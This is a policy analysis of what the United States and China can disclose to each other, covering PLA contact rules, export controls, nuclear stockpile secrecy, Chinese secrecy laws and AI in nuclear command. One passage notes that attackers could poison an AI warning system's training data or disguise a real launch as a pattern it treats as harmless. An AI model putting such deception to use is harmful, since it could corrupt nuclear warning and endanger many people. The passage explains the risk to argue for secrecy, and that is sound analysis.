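Section 1201 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000* (1999) further restricts meetings with the PLA. It bars the defence secretary from authorising an exchange that would "create a national security risk" by exposing the PLA to sensitive subjects.

The section lists twelve subjects. Zhou (2015), a scholar at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, names eight of them:

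- sending forces abroad
- nuclear operations
- advanced combined-arms and joint combat
- advanced logistics
- capabilities related to weapons of mass destruction
- surveillance and reconnaissance
- joint experiments in new ways of fighting
- military space operations

The other four are other advanced military capabilities, arms sales and technology transfers, the release of classified or restricted information, and access to Pentagon laboratories. The section exempts search-and-rescue and humanitarian operations and exercises.

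Congress acted after Chinese officers gained broad access to American warships, exercises and military manuals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Why Caution Is Needed in Military Contacts with China*. The Cox Report of 1999 and other reports that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets added to the pressure on Congress.

Section 1201 bans exposure to the listed subjects only when it would create a security risk. An American officer could presumably read out a published policy on nuclear launch decisions, but could not show a PLA visitor the command post where officers carry it out. The section covers only contacts between the armed forces and the PLA, so it would not normally apply to a meeting between Bessent and He Lifeng. It would apply to any military talks under the crisis communications memorandum that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to sign. Pentagon lawyers should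 check the current text before such talks, because Congress can amend the list or the reporting duties in any annual defence act.

Zhou argues that nothing has done comparable lasting harm to relations between the two militaries. That is hard to show, because high-level contacts continued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2010), the American defence secretary visited China in 2005 and a senior Chinese general visited the United States in 2006. China has also suspended contacts for other reasons, especially arms sales to Taiwan.

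Congress also required a report on past exchanges, including any exposure of classified information. The Department of Defense acknowledged in an internal memo that its data were incomplete because it often had no documentation. An official who briefs the PLA should record exactly what was said and shown, because later officials can't judge the next disclosure without knowing what China has already learned.

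### Technical advice and company secrets

American export controls cover knowledge as well as goods such as chips. Under the State Department's arms export rules, an American who helps a foreigner design, repair or operate a weapon generally needs a licence, even if the help is only a conversation. The department's policy is to refuse such licences for China. Commerce Department rules also treat the release of controlled technology as an export, though they exclude most published information.

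Advice about safety can fall under these rules too. In 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed carrying a satellite built by the American company Space Systems/Loral. Loral led a review of the accident, and the findings went to China without a licence. In 2002 the company agreed to pay a $14 million penalty. Advice that makes rockets more reliable can also make missiles more reliable. An American engineer who explained to Chinese officers why a drone had misidentified a target would raise the same problem.

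The rules exempt some transfers by the government, so they matter most for company engineers and academics who join a delegation. Officials should clear those experts' talking points as well as their own.

Federal law also makes it a crime for government employees to reveal companies' trade secrets, such as the methods they use to train a model, without legal authority. Declassification doesn't lift this restriction, because the information belongs to the company, which has to agree to its release.

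In June 2026 Trump signed an order that asks AI developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving other partners access. Sharing is voluntary, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Lawfare reports that the order is partly meant to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. The order also provides for classified tests of what advanced models can do in cyber attacks. If officials passed a company's information to Beijing without the company's consent, other companies would probably share less with Washington.

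### The changing secrecy of the stockpile

The American government can change what it keeps secret, as it has with the number of its nuclear warheads. In May 2010 the Obama administration published the size of the stockpile for every year since 1945. A senior defence official hoped that other countries would do the same, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a private group that tracks nuclear arsenals. The Pentagon later refused to give the group an updated figure, but the government then resumed releases.

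The United States has published its nuclear stockpile figure irregularly because the figure is Formerly Restricted Data. The Energy Department and the Pentagon must agree to each release, and none is automatic. They released the 2015 figure because the Federation of American Scientists had asked for it, according to the group's *Updated Nuclear Stockpile Figures Declassified*.

| Date of decision | Decision | Warheads in the stockpile |
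|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | Released the full history | 5,113 in September 2009 |
| March 2018 | Released | 3,822 in September 2017 |
| April 2019 | Refused the 2018 figure | |
| Late 2020 | Refused the 2020 figure | |
| 2021 | Released | 3,750 in September 2020 |
| Spring 2023 | Refused two requests | |
| 2024 | Released | 3,748 in September 2023 |

When the government refused in 2019 to disclose the size of the 2018 nuclear stockpile, it wrote only that it could not declassify the information "at this time", according to *Pentagon Blocks Declassification of 2018 Nuclear Stockpile* (Aftergood, 2019). ExchangeMonitor's *Pentagon Won’t Declassify Nuke Stockpile Size, Science NGO Says* (2019) reports that the Energy Department had not objected to release, so the Pentagon alone kept the number secret. A Pentagon working group also refused to release the 2020 figure, a decision that the Federation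 of American Scientists' *Trump Administration Again Refuses To Disclose Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Size* criticised as a break with past practice.

The changes don't follow party lines. The first Trump administration released one figure and then refused to release others, and the Biden administration also released some figures and withheld others. In 2023 the American government withheld the number while its diplomats urged other countries to be more open, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home*.

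The latest official figure for the American nuclear warhead stockpile known to be public is 3,748, reported in The War Zone's *Current American Nuclear Warhead Inventory Numbers Revealed*. The same official release showed that the United States dismantled 69 retired warheads in 2023, the fewest since 1994. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives an outside estimate of about 3,700 for 2026.

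### How much more to release

The United States publishes a great deal about its nuclear forces. The Pentagon releases reviews of nuclear policy and directives on autonomous weapons. Its budget requests list the costs of many warning and communication programmes, and senior commanders testify publicly to Congress. The United States does not publish its current nuclear war plans or the weaknesses of its NC3 systems. Its use of AI in those systems is also unclear to outsiders, and SIPRI calls the extent of AI use in nuclear command systems an area of growing uncertainty.

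Some unclassified information is still not public. In July 2026, the agency that maintains American warheads blacked out the entire unclassified summary of a study on ageing plutonium, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026).

The stockpile figures support the case for releasing more information, because keeping them secret protected very little. When the government published its total of 5,113 warheads in 2010, the leading outside estimate was off by only 13, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Slams Door On Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency*. The disclosure therefore taught China almost nothing it could use in an attack. Britain and France also published more about their own arsenals afterwards.

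But Russia and China did not follow, and China expanded its arsenal. This shows that Washington can't count on getting anything in return for openness, though the expansion had other causes and so doesn't show that openness failed to reassure Beijing. Opponents of release can also point out that harmless figures may reveal more together than separately. For instance, yearly stockpile and dismantlement figures give a rival some idea of how fast American factories can work. The case for secrecy is much stronger for NC3, because knowing a single weakness may be enough to plan an attack, and engineers may need years to fix it.

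The best facts to release are those that show a safeguard exists without showing how to defeat it. The Energy Department already presumes that officials can confirm a warhead's safety features while keeping its detailed design secret. The Pentagon could adopt a similar presumption for military software. An official could then confirm, if true, that a warning program is not connected to the launch system, without describing how engineers keep the two apart.

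## What Chinese rules and doctrine keep secret

American officials can usually find out from public rules who must approve what they tell Beijing. China's secrecy laws are also public, but they give Chinese officials less guidance because they define secrets broadly, leave military secrets to the armed forces and put the Communist Party in charge of secrecy policy. Chinese nuclear doctrine gives officials another reason to stay silent, because it relies on doubt about the size of the arsenal to help protect those weapons.

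### The State Secrets Law

China adopted its main secrecy law in 1988 and revised it in 2010 and 2024. The current version, the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2024), defines state secrets as matters vital to national security and interests that only a limited number of people may know for a given period. They can concern major policy decisions, defence, diplomacy, the economy, science and technology, or criminal investigations. Political parties' secrets can also qualify, and the national secrecy administration can add other subjects. The 2024 revision kept the broad definition from earlier versions, according to WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024).

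Chinese officials use catalogues to decide what is secret, rather than judging each fact from scratch. Under the rules that China's secrecy administration issued in 2025, each field has a catalogue that lists particular secrets, how sensitive they are, how long they stay secret and who may know them. China does not publish many of these catalogues, so a foreign negotiator often can't tell whether a question involves a secret.

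The same rules tell officials to classify as little as possible. Under the law, officials can be punished for classifying too much as well as too little, if serious consequences follow. Secrecy is probably still safer for an official's career, since superiors notice a leak more easily than a harmless fact that nobody released.

The Central Military Commission decides which military matters are secret and writes the PLA's own secrecy rules. China has no known counterpart to the US Energy Department's list of nuclear facts presumed to be open.

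NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) shows how the law's rule on sharing secrets in dealings with foreigners changed. Under the 2010 version, an organisation that needed to share a secret had to get approval from a central or provincial department and sign a confidentiality agreement with the recipient. The 2024 version instead refers to other state rules.

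If an organisation keeps a matter secret while working on it and then decides to make it public, formal publication ends the secrecy. Beijing may therefore find it easier to announce a fact publicly than to tell American officials in private.

The law also protects secrets that China is obliged to keep for other countries, so what Washington says in confidence could become a Chinese state secret. That should discourage leaks to the press, but it wouldn't stop the PLA from using what it learned.

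Officials must also protect "work secrets", a category below state secrets. A draft of the 2024 revision covered information whose leak would disrupt an organisation's work or harm national security or the public interest. The final version requires only that a leak would have "certain adverse effects". The category applies mainly to government bodies, and civil servants have had to keep work secrets since the Civil Servant Law of 2005, according to Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* A regulator's unpublished procedure for testing chatbots could be a work secret even if it had nothing to do with defence, so a refusal to discuss it would be weak evidence that it is dangerous or badly designed.

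### The data and espionage laws

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign justice or law enforcement bodies without official approval, according to DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). If someone used a Chinese AI model to attack an American hospital and the FBI asked the developer for logs stored in China, the developer would need Beijing's permission to share them. If it shared them without permission and the consequences were serious, it could be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and lose its business licence.

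Article 36, as worded, wouldn't cover a safety test result that a Chinese company sent to the American government's AI testing centre, because the centre is neither a court nor a police force. But the centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces chip export controls, so a cautious Chinese company would probably seek approval anyway.

Other articles of the law apply no matter who receives the data. Regional and sectoral authorities list "important data" in catalogues, and this data is subject to security rules before it leaves the country. Stricter rules apply to "core" data on national security and the main parts of the economy. The government can also put export controls on data. Rules from March 2024 loosened the requirements slightly by letting companies skip the security assessment for important data unless the authorities have told them, or announced publicly, that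 their data is important. The Central Military Commission makes separate rules for military data.

The Counter-Espionage Law, which China revised in 2023, is harder to plan around. Its definition of espionage already covered stealing, buying or illegally supplying state secrets and intelligence for foreigners. The revision added other documents, data and materials "related to national security and interests" (Article 4). The law doesn't define that phrase precisely, so an unclassified test report could fall within it. Article 33 lets the authorities stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if the trip might endanger national security.

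### An official, a weapons scientist and an AI company

A Chinese official can safely repeat published policy. Anything newer needs a secrecy review before publication, and the law requires the authorities to guard against the risk that separately harmless data becomes sensitive when combined. An official who needs another organisation's secret must get permission from that organisation's head or the head's delegate. An American delegation is therefore more likely to get a useful answer if it sends its questions well before the meeting.

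A weapons scientist has much less freedom. Staff with access to secrets need approval to travel abroad, and the authorities must refuse it if they think the trip would endanger national security. Restrictions on jobs and travel continue for a time after the scientist leaves the post. Under Chinese criminal law, supplying state secrets to foreigners can lead to life in prison or, in the most serious cases, execution.

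A Chinese weapons scientist who attends a Track II meeting therefore almost certainly has permission to be there, and their prepared remarks probably stay within what superiors allow. A small change from last year's remarks may be worth reporting to Washington. Pressing the scientist for more in the corridor is unlikely to work and could put them in danger.

A Chinese AI company has to protect its trade secrets and comply with the data and espionage laws. It may also have trouble sending its experts to meetings abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports, citing unnamed people, that leading staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval to leave the country. Beijing has long applied similar limits to nuclear scientists, but extending them to private companies is unusual.

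China tightened the limits in September 2026, the month the new AI dialogue began. It introduced exit bans for people it considers a danger to its industrial or technological security, according to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Two weeks later, *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to leave the country. Holding technical meetings in China would make it easier for Chinese engineers to attend.

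Some test results may be sensitive in China for political reasons that an American wouldn't expect. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that Beijing sees AI as a risk to the Party's rule as well as to international security. Chinese regulators test chatbots for forbidden political content, so a list of the questions a model failed could embarrass the Party even if it revealed nothing about weapons. An exchange limited to dangers such as biological weapons and hacking would avoid that problem.

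### Why a smaller force hides its numbers

The Chinese case for nuclear secrecy starts from the risk of a disarming first strike. Suppose a country has 50 missiles and its enemy can destroy 95% of those it finds. If the enemy finds them all, two or three survive, and missile defences might stop those. If ten stay hidden, about 12 survive, which makes attacking much more dangerous.

Publishing the total number of missiles would let an enemy know whether it had found them all, even though it wouldn't reveal where any of them are. An attacker that has found 40 missiles might risk a strike if it knows there are only 40, but it has good reason to hold back if it thinks there could be 50.

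Wu Riqiang, a Chinese nuclear scholar, made a similar argument in *Living with Uncertainty* (2020). He modelled nuclear attacks on China and found that its ability to retaliate had been far from assured. In his account, China deterred its enemies mainly because they couldn't be sure of destroying all its nuclear weapons.

Chinese official papers follow this logic. The 2019 defence white paper named one missile, the DF-26, and gave no other detail about the country's nuclear forces, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control*. In November 2025 the government published its first white paper on arms control in 20 years. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"* describes it as the first official statement of Chinese nuclear policy since the rapid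 growth of the arsenal became public. The 2025 white paper contains no warhead or missile numbers, and Rust (2025) argues in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* that China was never likely to give more detail.

### No first use as a kind of openness

The white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (China's State Council Information Office, 2025) argues for stating intentions instead of numbers. It says that "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance" in present conditions, and that each country should decide for itself what to reveal. Its main example is China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which it calls "the most practical measure of transparency". *White Paper on Arms Control in New Era Demonstrates Responsibility of China* (Guo, 2025), a commentary by a Chinese arms control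 analyst, presents the document as proof that China acts responsibly.

If China's no-first-use promise is true, other countries can learn from it when China would use nuclear weapons, which they can't learn by counting its warheads. China's behavior has also fit the promise. For decades it kept a small nuclear force and is thought to have stored most of its warheads apart from their missiles, which is poorly suited to a surprise attack.

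But a government can break a promise not to use nuclear weapons first within minutes, and inspectors can't verify that it intends to keep it. The Western scholars Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel also found in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015) that China had left some ambiguity about how its promise would apply if the United States attacked its nuclear forces with conventional weapons.

China's growing ability to react quickly raises another doubt about its no-first-use promise. The white paper says China is improving its early warning, command and control, and rapid response. A country that launches after its warning system reports incoming nuclear missiles may believe it is keeping such a promise, but if the alarm is false, it has started a nuclear war. The promise therefore reassures Washington only as far as Washington trusts China's warning system.

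The white paper asserts that strict rules and reliable technical safeguards prevent any accidental or unauthorised launch, and that units act only on the orders of the Central Military Commission. It doesn't describe the safeguards or mention any tests of them.

### The argument over size

American officials answer that China's case for secrecy weakens as its arsenal grows. The day after New START expired in February 2026, the US diplomat Thomas DiNanno complained in Geneva that China's nuclear arsenal had no limits and no transparency.

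The arithmetic partly supports him. With 1,000 missiles instead of 50, an attacker that found every one and destroyed 95% would still leave about 50. Hiding ten would raise the number of survivors by about a fifth, compared with nearly fivefold for the force of 50. Secrecy also encourages other governments to plan for the worst, which may lead them to build more weapons.

Some Chinese secrecy has little to do with protecting missiles. China used to declare its stock of civilian plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency each year, but stopped after reporting the figure for 2016. The declarations might have helped foreigners estimate how many warheads China could build later, but they wouldn't have helped anyone find a missile.

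Beijing replies that the gap between the two arsenals is still large. It argues that the countries with the biggest arsenals have the main responsibility to cut them, and that other nuclear powers should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". In 2020 Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would happily join talks the next day if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. Even if China has 1,000 warheads by 2030, the American stockpile would be nearly four times as large if it stayed at its present size.

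China also points to American missile defence, especially the planned Golden Dome system. If a defence could stop 40 of the 50 missiles that survived a first strike, China would have only ten left to deter the attack. China therefore has some reason to see even a force of 1,000 as vulnerable, although nobody has shown that Golden Dome could stop that many.

China's nuclear arsenal is smaller than that of the United States. This is a good reason for China to refuse equal cuts, but a weaker reason to refuse to publish any numbers. It could publish a rounded total, or a ceiling it doesn't intend to exceed, without revealing where its weapons are.

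Beijing may also have motives other than protection. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), the Chinese scholar Tong Zhao argues that China's leaders want a larger arsenal partly because they think it will make Washington treat China with more respect. For that to work, China has to show some of its arsenal. In September 2025 it paraded land-, sea- and air-launched nuclear missiles through Beijing while keeping its warhead total secret.

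China's reasons for hiding its missiles hardly apply to a statement that a person must confirm every alarm. American negotiators should therefore ask about AI separately from warhead numbers, which Beijing is likely to refuse to disclose.

Lonergan recounts that Bessent called in September 2026 for the two AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". The Chinese account of the summit that followed referred to exchanging views on risks and benefits. Bessent's wording may not have helped, because "transparency" may sound to a Chinese official like the demand that Beijing has resisted for years in nuclear talks. Chinese officials may be more receptive to a request for a particular notice or test procedure.

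### What Chinese diplomats may know

Even Chinese diplomats who are willing to answer a question may not know the answer. The law requires organisations to restrict each secret to the fewest people who need it, and the PLA applies its own rules to its secrets. It is not public how much the foreign ministry or He Lifeng's trade team may know about military software.

Two episodes suggest that the gap between China's military and its civilian officials can be wide. China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile on 11 January 2007, but its foreign ministry didn't confirm the test for 12 days. In January 2011 the PLA flew a new stealth fighter for the first time hours before Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, met President Hu Jintao. Gates came away thinking the civilian leaders hadn't known about the flight.

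Foreigners can't be sure that the ignorance was real, because a diplomat could feign it to avoid an awkward question, and a leader could feign surprise to avoid blame. Whether it was real or not, a Chinese diplomat's silence or confident denial is not good evidence about what the PLA has built.

For the treaty banning biological weapons, China has set up a group that brings together the foreign, defence and science ministries and other bodies, with the foreign ministry as the contact point. Washington could ask for a similar group for AI, with a named PLA office that clears answers between meetings. The United States would need to offer the same, since its Treasury officials can't speak for the Pentagon.

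### An open America and a closed China?

The table compares the two countries at the five levels of detail. It covers their nuclear forces, and also their commercial AI where the practice is very different.

| Level of detail | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Publishes nuclear policy reviews and keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first | Publishes white papers and promises no first use |
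| Procedure | Publishes an outline of who can order a launch but keeps war plans secret | States that units obey the Central Military Commission and gives few details |
| Test method | Describes some military testing in public reports; companies publish many of their own methods for AI models | Publishes very little on military testing; national standards tell developers how to test chatbots |
| Test result | Announces many missile tests; leading AI companies publish long safety reports | Announces few missile tests; AI companies usually publish less about safety |
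| Design | Keeps warheads and command systems secret; leading companies keep their best models secret | Keeps warheads and command systems secret; companies release many advanced models for anyone to download |

The United States is clearly more open than China about its nuclear forces at the middle three levels. Congress demands budgets, reports and testimony, and much of this material becomes public whether or not the Pentagon thinks it would reassure China. The Chinese government faces no similar pressure and mostly publishes what it wants foreigners to read.

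The contrast is weaker for policy. China states a simple rule for when it would use nuclear weapons, while the United States leaves this vague to deter non-nuclear attacks as well. Americans have good reasons to doubt the Chinese rule, but Chinese officials can fairly reply that Washington won't make the same promise. The United States has also withheld its stockpile total in several recent years.

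China does accept some inspections. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 under the treaty banning chemical weapons, including 508 at civilian industrial sites, according to China's State Council Information Office. It also supports a binding agreement to verify the ban on biological weapons. The United States rejected a draft of such an agreement in 2001, partly because inspections might have exposed its biological defence work and its companies' secrets. China seems more willing to accept inspectors when many countries follow the same rules and most visits are to civilian sites.

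The usual picture of China as the more secretive country is least accurate for the design of commercial AI. Anyone can download many models from DeepSeek and Alibaba and test them without Beijing's permission, while outsiders can usually reach the best American models only through services that their developers control. An American laboratory could therefore check some Chinese safety claims on its own computers. But it couldn't learn from the downloaded model what tests the company ran before release, or whether the PLA uses a modified version.

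## What can be said about AI in nuclear command

The United States and China have made one joint statement about AI and nuclear weapons, a single sentence in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a leader bases that decision on warnings and advice, and AI could distort both. A negotiator who wants to go further needs to know what each side has said about the rest of the process, and how much more it could safely say.

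### From sensor to launch order

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target. To respond before it lands, a country has to detect the launch, judge whether the alarm is real, work out its options, choose one and send the order.

Computers already do much of the sensing. Warning satellites and radars produce more data than a person could read, so programs filter it and alert an operator when a signal crosses a set threshold. Andrew Fishberg, a doctoral student in robotics at MIT, traces such programs back to the early Cold War in a chapter of *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Newer AI could pick out fainter or more complicated patterns.

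Officers then assess the alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. AI could help an officer in Petrov's position by comparing an alarm with radio traffic, satellite photographs and news reports. It could also produce a confident but wrong summary that a less sceptical officer would pass on.

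At the advice stage, planning software could suggest responses and rank them. A leader with ten minutes to decide would have little time to ask what the software had left out. Once the leader has decided, AI could help transmit the order by finding a working route through a damaged network. But a fault or an intruder in that system could send a false order or block a real one.

Fishberg sorts these uses into six levels, modelled on the car industry's scale for self-driving:

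- Level 0: traditional filtering of sensor data
- Level 1: modern machine learning added to that filtering
- Level 2: AI that summarises information for analysts
- Level 3: AI that recommends actions, using information that people give it
- Level 4: AI that gathers its own information and recommends actions, which a person must approve
- Level 5: a fully automatic launch system

Fishberg thinks the main danger at Levels 2 to 4 is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much even when people know it can be wrong. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, although human operators were supervising the system. He warns that people overseeing a Level 4 system could become "mere rubber stamps". A nuclear command system at that level would still comply with the joint statement as long as a person gave the final approval.

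| Stage | What the United States has said | What China has said |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Publishes budgets and general descriptions of its warning satellites | Says it is improving its early warning |
| Assessment | Promises a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president | Has warned that military AI could cause miscalculation, without describing its own practice |
| Advice | Says AI may speed up human decisions but must not replace them | No known statement on nuclear advice |
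| Decision | A human must control it | A human must control it |
| Transmission | Promises a human "in the loop" for actions critical to carrying out the president's decision | Says units act only on the orders of the Central Military Commission |

The Chinese warning about miscalculation comes from a 2021 position paper on military AI, which Lonergan quotes. China also mentioned the escalation of conflicts and damage to strategic stability in the same passage. Beijing has therefore publicly acknowledged that AI is dangerous before the final decision as well as during it, so American negotiators can start from a Chinese text.

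Both governments have spoken most clearly about the decision to use nuclear weapons, where they probably have the least use for AI. They have given far less detail about sensing and assessment, where AI is more useful and an error could be mistaken for an attack.

### The sentence agreed in Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The official Chinese summary also included the nuclear commitment, according to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The commitment is therefore better documented than the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, which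 is known only from Bessent's spoken account.

Little is public about how they reached the agreement. In early May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, said that the United States, Britain and France had promised to keep nuclear decisions under human control, and that he would welcome the same promise from China and Russia. The Geneva talks on AI followed less than two weeks later. In its readout from Lima, the United States credited those talks, along with the two countries' support for each other's UN resolutions on AI.

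Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States and China had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024) and called it an important first step (WUTC, 2024). Beijing agreed to it four months after suspending nuclear talks because of a dispute over Taiwan. This suggests China may accept a promise about AI that reveals no numbers or designs, even when it refuses to discuss its arsenal.

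A leader could honor the commitment by keeping full control of the decision and still start a war because a program falsely reported an attack. The two presidents did not define "control", so approving a machine's recommendation after a few seconds might count. They also did not say which human must decide, so a launch by a general with delegated authority would comply. The commitment has no legal force, and outsiders can't confirm that either country is keeping it.

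The promise did not require either government to give up any known plan to let a machine decide, but some people outside government had proposed something close to it. In 2019 the American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated response system, because fast new missiles could kill its leaders before they had time to act. Officials in either country can now cite the Lima sentence against a plan of that kind.

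Later talks have not clearly improved on the 2024 Lima sentence. Trump and Xi's September 2026 summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). In its readout, China affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", which is broader than the Lima sentence but does not mention nuclear weapons. Trump has not publicly made the Lima commitment with Xi, so a negotiator should ask Beijing to repeat the 2024 wording before trying to extend it.

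### American policy and the UN vote

The United States has gone further on its own. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." about starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. That wording extends the promise to the warnings and advice a president receives and to the transmission of orders. The word "critical" weakens the promise, because the Pentagon has not published a list of the actions it considers critical. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, reaffirmed the policy to the Senate in March 2025, but a president can replace a posture review without asking Congress.

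In December 2024 Congress passed a related policy in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025. Under it, the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". These safeguards include checks that an order is genuine and the requirement for deliberate human action to carry out the president's decision. The section states a policy and sets no penalty. In 2023 members of both parties introduced a stronger bill, which Congress did not pass. It would have barred federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Congress writes a new defence act every year, so a drafter should check the 2026 act before quoting section 1638 to Beijing.

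Both governments have been less willing to accept a rule written by others. In 2025 Mexico proposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command at the United Nations. In the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states took note of the Lima sentence and went further, calling for "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems as a whole until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons. They also urged the nuclear powers to publish policies that put this into practice and to tell other countries voluntarily how they do so, "without prejudice to national security".

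The General Assembly's First Committee approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Reaching Critical Will, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France among the opponents. China must have abstained, because it is not on that list and *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that all the nuclear-weapon states either opposed the resolution or abstained.

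The United States may support human control even though it voted against the resolution. Britain and France also voted against it, although it quotes their own policy of keeping humans involved in "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The American delegation said that a companion resolution on military AI risked leading to "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States probably opposed the nuclear resolution for similar reasons. The nuclear powers may also have objected to the resolution's link to abolishing their weapons, or to a demand that could apply to sensor filters that have run automatically for decades.

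*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank ORF, interprets the vote as reflecting the divide between countries with and without nuclear weapons. If that is right, Washington and Beijing have more in common on this subject than their different votes suggest, and they would do better to build on the Lima sentence than on the UN text. The Assembly also put the subject on its 2026 agenda, which gives both governments another chance to explain their objections.

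### Why the rest stays secret

An attacker who knew which sensors, command posts and links make up the NC3 architecture, and how they connect, could use that knowledge to choose what to destroy. If the attacker also knew which stages used AI, it would know where it could use deception instead of a physical attack.

AI also adds weaknesses to hide. Attackers can sometimes plant false examples in the data an AI system learns from, which is called data poisoning. If they knew which heat patterns a warning program treated as harmless, they could also try to make a real launch look like one of them, without altering the program. Even a description of a repaired weakness could suggest where to look for others.

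Delegated authority is the power to order a nuclear strike if the national leader is dead or out of reach. In the 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower secretly gave some American commanders limited authority of this kind, and the government did not release the documents for decades. An enemy might see killing the leader as a way to prevent retaliation if it knew that nobody else could give the order. If it knew which commanders could also give the order, it could target them too, and it might worry that one would act alone.

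The Soviet Union tried to solve the same problem with Perimeter, a system for retaliating even after an attack had killed the country's leaders. According to the historian David Hoffman, a few officers in a deep bunker would have made the final decision, though people often call the system the "Dead Hand" and describe it as fully automatic. The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so Western officials couldn't know at the time whether a machine could start a nuclear war.

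Officials can reduce this difficulty by separating the question of whether a human makes the decision from the question of which human makes it. Both governments have in effect already answered the first, so a clear denial that they have any automatic launch system would reveal little. They can still refuse to answer the second.

### What a mathematical proof can show

Testing alone can't show that a very rare failure won't happen. Fishberg gives the example of self-driving cars. Human drivers have roughly one fatal accident per million hours, so showing that a self-driving car is 1,000 times safer would take about a billion hours of driving, or more than 110,000 years. Engineers would have to start the test again after any change to the car.

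Nuclear warning has the same problem. By a standard statistical rule, a government would need about 300 years of operation without a false alarm to be 95% confident that a program will raise no more than one per century on average. Engineers can run simulations much faster, but these may leave out the unusual event that causes a failure.

Another kind of evidence is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of a system always meets a stated requirement. This is different from verifying that a country keeps its promises. Fishberg compares it to designing a bridge. Engineers decide what the bridge must carry, for instance one hundred trucks of 80,000 pounds each, and use equations for steel and concrete to show that the design can carry them, rather than piling weight on a bridge until it collapses. Then they inspect the finished bridge to make sure it matches their assumptions.

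Engineers might prove that a warning program will never report a launch unless the heat signal exceeds a certain strength, as long as the sensor's errors stay within a certain limit. If they later replace the sensor, they only need to show that the new one's errors stay within that limit. Fishberg thinks such proofs are realistic for many Level 1 systems because those systems work with numbers engineers can measure, although he notes the methods for neural networks are still new.

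A proof's value depends on the model and the requirement it uses. Soviet engineers could have proved that their warning program correctly handled every signal in their model, but sunlight on clouds could still have caused a false alarm if the model didn't include it. A proof also can't show that engineers chose the right requirement, that the installed program is the one they analysed, or that an officer will respond sensibly to an alarm.

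Language models are harder still, because nobody can write a formula for good advice or a fair summary. Fishberg cites the Kleinberg–Chouldechova theorem, which shows that an imperfect classifier generally can't have equal error rates of every kind across two groups if what it looks for is more common in one of them.

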